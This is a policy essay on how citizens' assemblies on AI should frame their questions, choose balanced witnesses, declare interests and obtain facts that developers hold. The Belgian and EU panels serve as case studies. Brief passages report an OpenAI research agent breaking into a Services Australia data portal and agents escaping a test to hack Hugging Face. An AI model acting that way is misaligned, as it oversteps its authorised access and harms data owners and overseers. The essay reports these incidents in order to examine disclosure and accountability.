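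The Commission adopted its initiative in July 2023. Bürgerrat's *Virtual worlds for everyone*, on a German website about citizens' assemblies, describes the initiative as "largely inspired" by the panel. Petit and Oleart found that the Commission kept the panel's input mostly separate and used it to support its own arguments. The Commission named five recommendations, none of them for sanctions, that its planned actions would address. They cover funding, joint forums with companies and researchers, teacher training, health research, and a leading role for the EU.

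The companies' enthusiasm later cooled. Meta, which had changed its name from Facebook because of the metaverse, confirmed in December 2025 that it was reducing resources for it, according to Fortune (2025). Bloomberg's *Meta Begins Job Cuts as It Shifts From Metaverse to AI Devices* (2026) reports that the next month the company began cutting more than 1,000 jobs in its metaverse division and moved money towards AI wearables and phone features. The members could not have foreseen this, and one company's retreat does not prove that virtual worlds have no future. Still, advice to wait before spending public money would have been sensible in 2023, and the members were not invited to give it under their remit.

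### Belgium's three questions

The Belgian panel of 2024 had a looser remit. The organisers asked members how AI should develop further in Europe, what risks and opportunities they saw, and what politicians and companies should concentrate on over the next five years. A member could have answered the first question with "more slowly" or even "not at all". Petit and Oleart nevertheless think that the organisers treated the development of AI as inevitable and encouraged a competitive outlook by stressing that Europe was lagging behind the United States and China. The panel also had less to decide because the EU institutions had agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, two months before the panel's first weekend.

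The organisers left out the technical workings of AI as outside citizens' expertise. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union gives reasons for two other choices they made about the scope of the discussion. They asked for a vision of how AI might develop instead of recommendations on what the EU should or should not do, because technical details could soon be out of date. They began with demonstrations and the members' own impressions, because a formal presentation of AI and its challenges would itself have imposed a frame on the discussion.

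Each reason has some force. A lecture on how language models work can easily take up a day, and whoever gives it will decide what seems important. But members still need some picture of AI, and they will get it elsewhere if the organisers do not supply it. Petit and Oleart report that the organisers gave no initial briefing but circulated a list of books, films and television series, including a book by Microsoft's president, another by the head of Microsoft AI, and the dystopian series *Black Mirror*. The demonstrations probably had more influence than the list. Petit and Oleart conclude that the organisers gave up some of their control over the framing to others, including people from the industry.

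The panel still covered some technical matters. Experts answered the question "what is AI?" on the first Sunday, and the second weekend included a general introduction to AI and the AI Act. The members wanted more of this. In their second key message, they wrote that people need to understand how AI works, including where the data comes from and how developers train a system, to know what they are dealing with. They also made recommendations, despite the request to avoid them. For example, they wanted Europe to be able to force companies that misused AI or broke European rules to withdraw AI systems from its market.

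The organisers were right that members did not need to become engineers, but they left out background that members did need. A panel can manage without the mathematics of neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, but it needs to know who builds the systems, what they are trying to build next, how they test the result and what they cannot predict about it. Someone who does not know that developers are sometimes surprised by their own models has little reason to consider "not yet" as an answer. To avoid imposing a single frame, the organisers could have had two people with different views give short introductions.

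### Questions that lay people can answer

Panels are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept for the things it values. Specialists have no more authority than anyone else on whether faster medical research is worth a greater danger of misuse, because the answer depends on what people care about and who would bear the harm. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate made similar judgments when it turned a national emissions target into policy proposals and debated how to share the burden fairly.

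Panels are badly suited to finding out why an AI system has failed, because this takes specialist knowledge and often has to happen within hours. A panel cannot run an emergency response either, but it can decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency. For example, it could recommend that a regulator may take a model offline for two weeks on its own authority but needs parliament's approval for longer. Officials could then act quickly within limits that the public had helped to set.

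Afterwards, a panel can review whether officials and companies acted legitimately. It can ask whether the regulator had good reason to act, stayed within its limits, and treated the people affected fairly. Technical investigators would first have to establish what happened, but panel members could then judge the conduct by standards that ordinary people share.

Leaving facts to specialists and values to citizens works well when the specialists agree. Suppose a panel will accept a chance of up to 1 in 1,000 that a new model causes a serious accident. If every expert puts the chance at about 1 in 10,000, the model meets the panel's standard. But if the developer's estimate is 1 in 10,000 and independent scientists' estimate is 1 in 100, the panel's limit falls between them, and whoever chooses which estimate to use decides whether the model is permitted.

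Choosing an estimate involves values as well as technical knowledge. A cautious person would use the higher figure until someone showed it was wrong, while a person more worried about losing the benefits would use the lower one. That is a judgement about who should bear the consequences of a mistake, and citizens can make it. They can also decide who has to prove what, for instance that a developer must show its model is safe before selling it. Defining a "serious accident" involves values too, because someone must decide whether the term covers the loss of 10,000 jobs or only deaths.

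Values also affect which facts people receive. The two facts in the pensions briefing may both have been accurate, but whoever picked them had already decided that cost mattered more than, say, how long manual workers live after they retire. A convenor who gives members no say over "the facts" may therefore also keep some of the most important value judgements from them.

It is more realistic to let a panel give conditional answers where the facts are in dispute. Members could recommend one policy if a danger proves real, another if it does not, and a third until anyone knows. The weakness is that someone must later decide which condition has been met. If the panel does not name an independent body to do so, the job may fall to the developer, which has an interest in the result.

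### Opening a closed remit

Suppose a government wants advice on frontier AI and drafts this question: "How can our country make the most of frontier AI while keeping people safe?" The phrase "make the most of" assumes that the country wants the technology, and "while" implies that it can have the benefits and the safety together, though the question sounds balanced because it mentions both. Members could recommend research funding, training or stricter tests, but they could not easily say that the benefits do not justify the risk.

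A common compromise is to ask under what conditions AI should be used. Members can then set strict conditions, which may amount to "not yet", but they still cannot answer "not at all". An open question has to list both answers as options, because people rarely volunteer an answer that the organisers seem to have ruled out.

| Remit | What members can answer | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| How can our country make the most of frontier AI while keeping people safe? | Ways to invest, train people and reduce risks as development continues | "Not yet", "not at all", and doubt about whether the benefits are worth the risk |
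| Under what conditions should the government allow companies to build AI models more capable than today's? | Light or strict conditions, including some that nobody can meet yet | "Not at all", and the view that no conditions are necessary |
| Should the government allow companies to build AI models more capable than today's: yes, yes with conditions, not yet, or not at all? Please give your reasons. If you answer "not yet", what would have to happen first? | Any of the four answers | How schools, hospitals and employers should use the AI that already exists |

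Even the open version frames the issue, by focusing on future models and the government's power to permit them. That may suit people who fear those models more than people already suffering from present ones. A trade union might prefer to ask who will gain from automation, and an environmental group might ask how much electricity the country should use for AI. Barisione's starting rule for organisers is to ask how else people might think about the topic. He suggests that they consult a wide range of organisations, identify the two or three basic framings, and involve advocates of each in writing the briefing and speaking to members. Independent analysts could also encourage members early on to consider other framings.

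A government that cannot stop frontier AI development abroad can still refuse to subsidise it, keep certain models out of public services or ban their sale at home, so it can still offer panel members the answer "not at all". Some officials will object that this would mislead members, because no single country can stop frontier AI. The objection has some merit, since a panel should know what its convenor can do, and the government should therefore list these powers next to the question. If it has already decided to go ahead, it should say so and let members record their disagreement.

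An open question also takes more time. Members may spend so long on whether to go ahead that they have little time left for the conditions. A convenor can solve this by dividing the work into stages, each with its own question. *Framing Questions for Dialogue and Deliberation* (Barnes, 2026) recommends different guiding questions for dialogue, deliberation and decision-making. A panel on frontier AI might begin with what members hope for from more capable models and what they would refuse to accept. It could then compare the arguments for the four answers before choosing between them. All members, including those who voted "not at all", would work on the conditions, so that the convenor would still have their advice if the majority chose to go ahead.

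Before the first session, the convenor can test the wording of the question on two people, one who strongly favours frontier AI and one who strongly opposes it. Each should be able to answer directly with their real opinion. If either has to begin by disputing the question, the convenor should rewrite it.

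## Choosing witnesses and checking their balance

The remit determines which answers members can give, and the witnesses strongly influence which of those answers members find convincing. *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020) cites research suggesting that the information members receive influences their opinions more than anything else in a mini-public. Organisers choose most of that information. *Evidence in Deliberative Mini-Publics* (Curato, Farrell and colleagues, 2023) notes a common worry that organisers and sponsors may use expert evidence to manipulate the discussion.

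Organisers usually promise a balanced set of witnesses. Balance can mean equal time for and against, a spread of interests, or expert views represented in proportion to their support. A list that meets one of these standards can fall far short of another.

### Three meanings of balance

Equal time works best when a question has two recognisable sides. In 2013 and 2014, researchers held three citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland. Each jury heard two witnesses in favour, two against and one neutral witness who explained the background.

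Opinion on AI does not divide neatly into for and against. A researcher who fears losing control of future models and a union official who objects to software managing warehouse staff may both count as "against", but they disagree about what the danger is and what to do about it. Adding two enthusiasts would make the programme look balanced without making the disagreement any clearer. Giving each side equal time can also make a view that hardly any expert holds look like half of expert opinion.

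Strict equality also allows one side to silence the other by withdrawing. In 2000, an Australian jury considered a law on refundable deposits for drinks containers, and speakers from the drinks and packaging industry withdrew at the last minute. According to Carson and Schecter's *Choosing Expert Speakers*, the organisers told the experts who supported deposits to stay away too, and gave jurors a library of written information instead. An AI developer could keep its critics from addressing a panel in the same way.

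Organisers who want a spread of interests invite someone from each group with something at stake. A British citizens' summit on climate change did this in 2007, with speakers from government, business, trade unions, a consumer body and academia. Roberts and colleagues record that none of them put an opposing argument. The government's speaker also had 20 minutes, half the total, while the others had five each. Speakers from different kinds of organisation may also agree about AI. Those from a ministry, a company and a university, for example, may all want more public money for a national AI industry.

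Choosing speakers in proportion to each view's support among experts is sensible where experts broadly agree, for example on whether human activity is warming the climate. With frontier AI, it is hard to say whose opinions to count. If only people who build the models qualify, many of them will be developers' employees, and if economists, lawyers and security researchers qualify too, the proportions change. Minority views can also be left out. In a programme of 12 speakers, a view held by 5 per cent of experts would get 0.6 of a speaker. If those experts think a new model could cause a catastrophe, panel members should hear that view even though most experts disagree, because members have to decide how much weight to give a small chance of enormous harm.

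A convenor can use all three standards, each for a different part of the programme. Witnesses on disputed facts should reflect the range of expert opinion and include the best-argued minority view. Witnesses on the effects of AI should include the people affected. For the final choice, each answer the remit allows should have at least one advocate, so if the panel may answer "not at all", at least one witness should argue for that answer.

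In *Experts and evidence in public decision making*, Roberts and Lightbody (2017) also see a use for well-informed but undecided people, who can show members how to weigh competing considerations. Such people are scarce, and organisers in Oregon, where panels review proposals before a public vote, found neutral witnesses particularly hard to identify.

### Counting the Belgian witnesses

The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union thanks 35 "guest speakers and experts consulted in preparation" at the end of its report on the 2024 panel, and gives an affiliation for all but one. They are grouped by affiliation below.

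| Affiliation | People | Share | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and an industry federation | 12 | 34% | Sparkle (3), Microsoft (2), Espaces-Mobilités (2), Agoria, Cronos, Kapernikov, Pepite, Python |
| Universities and research institutes | 11 | 31% | FARI (4), UCLouvain (2), VUB (2), University of Antwerp (2), KU Leuven with the Royal Military Academy |
| Government and public bodies | 7 | 20% | VDAB, the Flemish employment service (2), and five others, including a secretary of state |
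| Hospital | 3 | 9% | UZ Brussel |
| Other | 2 | 6% | BeCode, which teaches coding, and one person without an affiliation |

Companies are the largest group but make up only about a third of the total, and Microsoft is the only big international developer among them. The academic group is less varied than it looks, because nine of the 35 people came from institutions linked to one university, VUB. VUB runs the AI institute FARI with Brussels' French-speaking university, and UZ Brussel is VUB's hospital. The organisers may simply have found it easier to recruit people who lived nearby.

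The list includes no trade union, consumer organisation, digital-rights group or organisation working on AI safety. No one is listed as a worker whose job AI has changed or as the victim of a deepfake, though the person without an affiliation may have been one. The panel nevertheless told trade unions, in its message on work, to take responsibility for adapting to AI. Petit and Oleart, who observed all three weekends, also noticed that unions and critical civil society groups were missing. They point out that one such group, EDRi, was arguing at the time that the AI Act did too little for human rights. EDRi's office is in Brussels, where the panel met.

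This list of names is weak evidence of what members heard, because it combines people who spoke to the panel with people the organisers only consulted, and it does not show how long anyone spoke. The number of experts is also uncertain. Petit and Oleart count more than 40, but Hendrik Van de Velde, the diplomat who coordinated the panel, speaks of "a dozen experts" in *Citizens Can Handle Complexity*, an interview published by Missions Publiques, one of the firms that ran the panel. He may have meant only the main speakers, while Petit and Oleart may have included people who demonstrated products. Affiliation is a poor guide to opinion, since a company's engineer may warn of dangers and a professor may be an enthusiast.

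These limits make the proportions in the table unreliable, but they hardly affect the finding that some groups were missing. Petit and Oleart counted at least six more people than the official list and still found nobody from those groups. They also describe the experts' contributions on the first weekend as mostly positive about AI, except on topics such as deepfakes. This is their judgement, and they are critics of panels like this one, but it is consistent with the official list.

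The oversight committee had seven members. Three came from public institutions and one each from UCLouvain, the Hungarian democracy organisation DemNet and Microsoft. The seventh had posts at both VUB and the Belgian foreign ministry, which had convened the panel. One of the three from public institutions worked at Belgium's mission to the EU, so the ministry had close ties to at least two of the people supervising it.

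The committee's main tasks were to watch over the process, with special attention to ethical and social concerns, and to promote the panel in Belgium and Europe. Choosing or approving witnesses was not among them. A person who has agreed to promote a panel may hesitate to complain publicly about its speakers. Van de Velde offers a possible explanation for this double role. The ministry had money for communication, and he thought a panel would be more interesting than another publicity campaign about Europe.

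Microsoft therefore had two people on the list of experts and one on the committee, and the reading list included books by its executives. The organisers also used its software, including an OpenAI model, to test whether AI could transcribe and summarise the discussions, and the official report praises the results. None of this proves that Microsoft influenced the members' text, which criticises the power of large AI companies. But no other company had as many connections to the panel, and the organisers could have given the committee seat to someone else.

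The organisers invited many stakeholders because AI is a broad and poorly understood subject, and they wanted members to compare different views and adjust their own. Members chose the themes, and speakers had to respond to points members had raised. Jonathan Moskovic, who sat on the oversight committee, told Democracy Technologies (2024) that everyone can have a say in such a process if they have enough time and the methods are inclusive. Van de Velde sees the final text, which includes members' worries about data and monopolies and their hopes for work and health, as proof that citizens can handle contradiction.

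Letting members choose the themes makes it harder for a speaker to give a standard company presentation. But members did not choose the speakers. When they raised monopolies, they depended on the organisers to find people who could explain possible remedies, and a consumer organisation would probably have suggested different ones from a software company. The themes were not entirely the members' own either, because they chose them after trying out applications in fields such as health, defence, job placement and the media. All of these fields became themes, though most people would probably have thought of them anyway.

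### New witnesses for the last weekend

According to Petit and Oleart, members were so critical of AI in the early sessions that the organisers changed their selection of experts for the third weekend to "re-balance" this negative view, although no expert had attacked AI directly. The official report does not mention this change. The account therefore depends on Petit and Oleart, who observed the panel, interviewed organisers and took detailed notes, but who also regard the panel as citizenwashing.

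If they are right, the organisers tried to balance the members' opinions when they should have balanced the witnesses. Balanced witnesses let members form their own opinions, which may turn out lopsided. A judge who called more prosecution witnesses because the jury seemed likely to acquit would be interfering with the verdict. If the first two weekends had consisted mainly of attacks on AI, adding more favourable speakers would have been fair, but the organisers would have needed to show that imbalance from the talks rather than from the members' reactions.

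The change was more serious because the new experts were the last to advise members before the vote. Members' trust in AI rose during the panel, but nobody can tell how much the new experts contributed to the rise.

### Whether developers should testify

The case for excluding developers is that they have many other ways to reach the public. Testifying gives a company's claims the authority of the panel, and a skilled spokesperson may impress members more than a hesitant scientist. Roberts and Lightbody report that witnesses' affiliations and speaking styles affect how truthful jurors think their claims are. Independent researchers can also explain much of what is publicly known about AI models.

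Even if a panel doesn't hear from developers, their claims will reach it through other witnesses, and a professor or an official may be unable to answer when a member asks how the company carried out a test. A developer's employee can answer, or refuse in front of the members. Developers are also the best source on what they intend to do, such as whether they would delay a model if a regulator asked. If the panel's report criticises companies that never had a hearing, a government that dislikes the report could easily dismiss it.

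Developers should testify, but as interested parties. Their staff should not introduce the subject or be the last to comment on a draft. Organisers should ask for someone who has worked on testing or safety rather than public relations staff, who usually know less about the models and are more practised at persuasion. On the same day, members should hear from someone who disputes the company's main claims. A rival developer is a poor choice for this, because companies that compete for customers may still both want light regulation.

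If a developer refuses to come, the other witnesses should speak anyway. The organisers can tell members about the refusal and give them the company's published position. This would have been better for the Australian jury than sending the other side home.

### What witnesses should declare

Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, define a conflict of interest in a way that suits panels well. A person has one when others rely on their judgement and they have an interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable. A person can therefore have a conflict without acting on it, so organisers should tell both witnesses and members that asking for a declaration is not an accusation.

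Petit and Oleart found that members of the panel on virtual worlds learned little about the experts' possible conflicts of interest and so had difficulty judging what they heard. Most of the expert input came from European Commission staff, followed by academics and researchers, then company representatives and IT consultants. The Commission was preparing its own initiative on the subject, so its staff also had an interest to declare.

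A useful declaration would cover the past five years and include:

- pay, shares and consultancy fees from any organisation that builds or sells AI, and any job there that the witness is seeking or has accepted
- research grants, free computing power and early access to models, including what goes to the witness's department or research group. A professor who receives nothing personally may still depend on a company to pay their doctoral students
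- the main funders of the witness's organisation. This applies to campaign groups and AI-safety charities too, because a single wealthy donor may pay most of their costs
- ties to the convenor or the organisers, such as a contract, a former job or a seat on a committee
- any part the witness or their employer has played in building an AI model, which members of the Swiss panel should have known about EPFL
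- public campaigning for or against a law or policy that the panel may discuss.

Panel members are unlikely to read a long declaration of interests, so each witness should begin by stating their most important interest in one sentence, such as "A developer pays for two of the five researchers in my group." The full declaration can go online.

When witnesses disclose their interests, panel members know to be careful, but they do not know which claims are wrong. They may distrust an honest witness or forgive a misleading one for being open. They still need to hear from someone with different interests.

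### Academics and industry money

Organisers often treat academics as independent witnesses, and many are, but companies fund a noticeable share of AI research. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied the acknowledgements in papers from ten leading AI conferences. Industry had funded 4 per cent of the papers in 2016, 11 per cent in 2020 and 9 per cent in 2022, with an average of 10 per cent for 2018 to 2022. The true figures are probably higher, because authors do not always acknowledge their funding.

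Bosten and Kleinberg looked instead at authors' employers, using 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots. At least one author had an industry affiliation in 27.65 per cent of the papers, and in more than a third of those from 2024. Fewer than 3 per cent of all the papers had only industry authors, so most papers with an industry author also had authors from outside industry.

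The two results measure different things, because a company can fund a paper without employing any of its authors, or employ an author without appearing in the acknowledgements. Neither study includes consultancy fees or hopes of a future job, though Gnewuch and Ruas cite research in which a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. They also cite a finding that 59 per cent of papers on ethical and social questions in top AI journals had at least one author with financial ties to big technology companies. This finding bears directly on panels, since the academics most likely to testify are those who study AI's effects on society.

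None of these figures shows that company money changes what academics conclude about AI. The evidence for such an effect comes mainly from other fields. Bosten and Kleinberg report that medical studies with drug-company funding tended to favour the company. In nutrition, studies funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely as those without industry money to reach a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion. AI research, like medical research, is expensive and commercially valuable, so a similar bias is plausible, but Bosten and Kleinberg do not claim to have found one.

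Company funding could still affect a panel through the choice of academics. Gnewuch and Ruas classed 12 per cent of industry-funded papers as highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of those with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cite one another. An organiser who looks for the best-known researchers will therefore find a disproportionate number with industry funding. But about nine papers in ten acknowledged no industry funding, so an organiser willing to invite less famous researchers should be able to find independent ones.

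Funding can also change the result of an audit. The Belgian report does not say who funds the 11 academics on its list. If four of them had grants from technology companies, the number of people with industry ties would rise from 12 to 16, which is 46 per cent of the total. A convenor can avoid this uncertainty by asking about funding before sending invitations.

### A procedure for choosing witnesses

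Roberts and colleagues rank five ways of choosing witnesses, from least to most preferable: the convenor recommends them, an oversight committee recommends them, members set the criteria, members choose from a list of willing candidates, and members name the witnesses themselves.

Giving members complete freedom to choose witnesses has drawbacks. Members who are new to a subject do not know what they need to ask. Carson and Schecter warn that they may choose celebrities, who are rarely available, or people who confirm what they already think. Members will miss important subjects if they choose too early, but waiting too long may mean that a witness is no longer available.

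Two juries on nuclear waste and fuel in South Australia in 2016 combined both approaches. The first, with 50 members, chose from 85 people who had made submissions to an official inquiry. The second had 350 members and a list of 200 candidates. A group of stakeholders had suggested 160 of them, and jurors had added the other 40. Carson and Schecter call the session in which jurors set their priorities lengthy and "somewhat-chaotic", but a panel of 60 should find it easier to agree.

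The following procedure gives organisers responsibility for the first witnesses and members a real choice of the later ones.

1. About four months before the first session, the organisers appoint two groups. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly*, a guide to running citizens' assemblies, recommends a content group of people with different views to assemble the evidence, and a separate oversight group. Developers and their critics can both sit on the content group. Nobody who works for a developer or the convenor, or depends on either for money, should sit on the oversight committee. Citizen Network's *DIY Democracy* bars committee members from being witnesses, and it would be sensible to extend this rule to their employers. In Belgium, Microsoft and VUB would both have had to choose between supervising the panel and informing it.

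2. Anyone may nominate a witness, including members of the public, as guidance from the RSA, a British charity, suggests. Nominees declare their interests and explain in a few lines what they would add. The organisers should start early and budget for fees. In Scotland they approached 25 people to find seven witnesses, one of whom came from the project's own supervisory board because nobody else was available. None of the ten projects that Roberts and colleagues compared paid its witnesses for their time. A company's employee can usually attend on full salary, while a volunteer from a small campaign group may lose a day's pay.

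3. The content group fills about two-thirds of the speaking time and leaves the rest for witnesses whom members will choose. It makes a table of the main claims that members will hear, with the name of someone who will dispute each one. An empty space shows where a witness is missing.

4. Neither the convenor nor any developer can veto a witness. Anyone may object to the oversight committee, but only because a nominee has hidden an interest, lacks relevant knowledge or would repeat what another witness will say. The committee decides and publishes its reasons. It cannot reject people for their opinions.

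5. Before the first session, the organisers publish each witness's name, declaration, nominator, role and speaking time, along with the names of organisations that declined to take part. A reader could then carry out the Belgian audit without guessing who had spoken. Involve's *Standards for citizens' assemblies*, from a British charity that runs such assemblies, also require organisers to publish the briefing materials and the membership of the advisory group, and to live-stream all evidence sessions. Many organisers fall short of this. Roberts, Salamon and colleagues (2022), in *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics*, reviewed 23 British panels on climate change and found no detailed account of how any of them had chosen its witnesses or overseers.

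6. At the end of the first weekend, members list the questions that nobody has answered and the people they have not heard from. At an Australian conference on genetically modified food in 1999, for example, participants asked for an ethicist, whom the steering committee had not thought to invite. The organisers then offer several candidates for each gap, and members can add names of their own. If a celebrity is unavailable, they can ask that person to suggest someone with the same position. Members vote on the list, but any group of ten can also call one witness without majority support, so that the majority cannot hear only from people who agree with it. The Belgian panel had four weeks between sessions, which would be enough time to invite people. Recruitment may even become easier, since Roberts and Lightbody found that invitations succeeded more often when jurors had chosen the witnesses.

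7. After the first session, the organisers may change the programme only if a witness withdraws, an error needs correcting or members ask for something that is missing. They record each change and the reason for it in a public log. Members' enthusiasm or hostility towards AI is never a sufficient reason.

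## Getting facts that the companies hold

A panel that chooses its witnesses carefully can still get most of its information about frontier AI from a single company. If a professor, an official, a journalist and a campaigner all quote the same safety test, which they all read about in the developer's own document, the panel has only one source for it. Organisers should therefore ask who produced each important fact and who could have withheld it.

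### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how long a fact can stay inside a company. Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent at OpenAI was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the following months from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

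OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. By then 92 days had passed since the breach, 83 of them before OpenAI told anyone in the government. The prime minister complained about the delay, as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

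If a panel had met in Canberra that August and invited OpenAI's fiercest critics and the head of the AI Safety Institute, none of them could have told it about the breach. In July, even an honest witness from OpenAI might not have known about it. Panel members would not have discovered it by trying the company's products either, because it involved an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models.

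The papers became public on 23 November because Senator Fatima Payman had requested them. They came from the government, so they are a poor guide to anything OpenAI did not tell officials.

### Who produces the facts

| Source | Who produces the facts | Who can withhold them |
|---|---|---|
| System cards and risk reports | The developer | The developer |
| Safety frameworks required by California and New York | The developer | The developer, within limits set by law |
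| Incident reports under the same laws | The developer | The developer, if it decides that an incident does not qualify, and then state officials |
| Disclosures under the EU AI Act | The developer | The developer, where the Act allows it, and EU officials |
| Evaluators such as METR | The evaluator, using the company's models and data | The company, by limiting access or requiring redactions |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government scientists, mostly with the company's cooperation | The company, by refusing access, and the government |
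| Auditors under the White House Accord | An auditor hired by the company | The company and its board |
| UN scientific panel | Researchers whose work the panel reviews | Whoever holds the unpublished data |
| Whistleblowers | An employee or former employee | The employee, often under pressure from the company |

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks and how it was tested. System cards are often long and frank, and witnesses quote them because they contain results that nobody else has. But the developer chooses which tests to run and how to word the findings.

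The wording of a company's report can matter as much as the numbers. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that put the speed-up AI gave its research at less than a factor of two. It also let METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. Someone reading only the public version would have thought Anthropic more certain than it was.

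METR also drew on the private material in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators agree with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models in July were low, but they think it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What the law makes developers disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report on each new frontier model and a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Developers may leave out trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. A panel on frontier AI should read these documents, but a panel on AI at work or in schools will find little in them because they deal with catastrophes.

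Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

If OpenAI had followed these time limits in the Medicare case, counting from 12 August, it would have reported the breach by 27 August under California's rule and by 15 August under New York's. But California probably did not require a report. The state's definition mostly covers incidents that cause death, injury or a catastrophe, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer, and a break-in at a statistics portal does not easily fit that definition. Any report would also have gone to officials in California rather than Canberra, and the public cannot obtain such reports through a records request.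 From 2027 the state will publish annual anonymised summaries.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the material they used for training. This partly provides the check on datasets that the Belgian panel wanted. Developers must also give technical documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, and those with the most powerful models must report serious incidents to it. Officials have to protect trade secrets in what they receive, so if the European Commission convened a panel on frontier AI, its staff might know relevant facts that they could not tell the members.

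### Governments, the UN and insiders

Scientists at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test models themselves, so they can tell a panel what they found rather than what a company reported. However, they have relied on developers to give them access voluntarily. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) announced a hearing to which the British MPs had invited the four companies and the institute. One possible question was whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing.

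MPs are also unsure what companies have to report, and a citizens' panel would start out knowing less than they do. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a letter from the House of Commons (2026), the chair of the science committee asked the minister for AI what reporting requirements applied to such incidents.

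An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 gives the American government its own route to unreleased models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a draft allowed 90 days to review a model before its release, and that the signed version allows 30, after industry objected. A government that has reviewed a model can brief a panel on it, but it may not want to if the findings embarrass a company it hopes to attract.

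The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. They come from universities, companies, governments and civil society. The UN panel assesses existing research, so it suits a citizens' panel that wants a summary from people whom no single country or company selected. It cannot make a developer hand over unpublished results, and its members may have to rely on the same system cards as everyone else for information about the newest models.

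Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has decided to hide, but they can also be wrong or know only one part of the company, and a panel may have no second source to check them against. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not if they report it to a citizens' panel. An employee invited to reveal secrets at a session could lose their job, so the organiser should direct them to a lawyer or a regulator first. Former employees can describe in general terms how a company makes decisions, as far as their contracts allow.

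### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have recently offered outside evaluators much more access. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised them permanent access on 12 September 2026. They would have "employee-like access", check whether the company kept its safety commitments, and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge within hours.

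Anthropic began to carry out its pledge in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work, while Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It says that independent evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A panel hearing from Accenture should still ask about its business with AI companies, as it should with any large consultancy.

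METR spent most of the late summer examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In November it concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times, and a calculation that included other developers' models gave 1.4.

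A panel asked whether AI development is going too fast would want to know which of these figures to believe, but the evidence that might help is largely secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders who cannot see it cannot check whether they would have interpreted it as METR did. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

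Critics doubt that evaluators like these can hold a company to account. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that the company can take away any authority METR has. The essay quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in the same research centre as some of those employees.

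SE Gyges wrote this before METR's November reports, which partly answer the objection about closeness. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold and drew attention to the redactions, which a captured evaluator would probably not have done. The reports don't answer the objection about authority. Anthropic decided what METR could publish, so METR could describe the missing evidence only in general terms.

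Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, object on different grounds in their essay proposing a global assembly. They think evaluators with this kind of access could report whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace, but they argue that evaluators engaged by the companies and using the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

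A citizens' panel has a related problem, even though it doesn't compete with anyone. An evaluator may be able to tell members truthfully that a model is below the developer's threshold. But if the members have to decide how much risk the public should accept, they need to question the threshold itself. They should ask the evaluator what the model can do and how sure anyone is, and treat "below the threshold" as the company's judgement.

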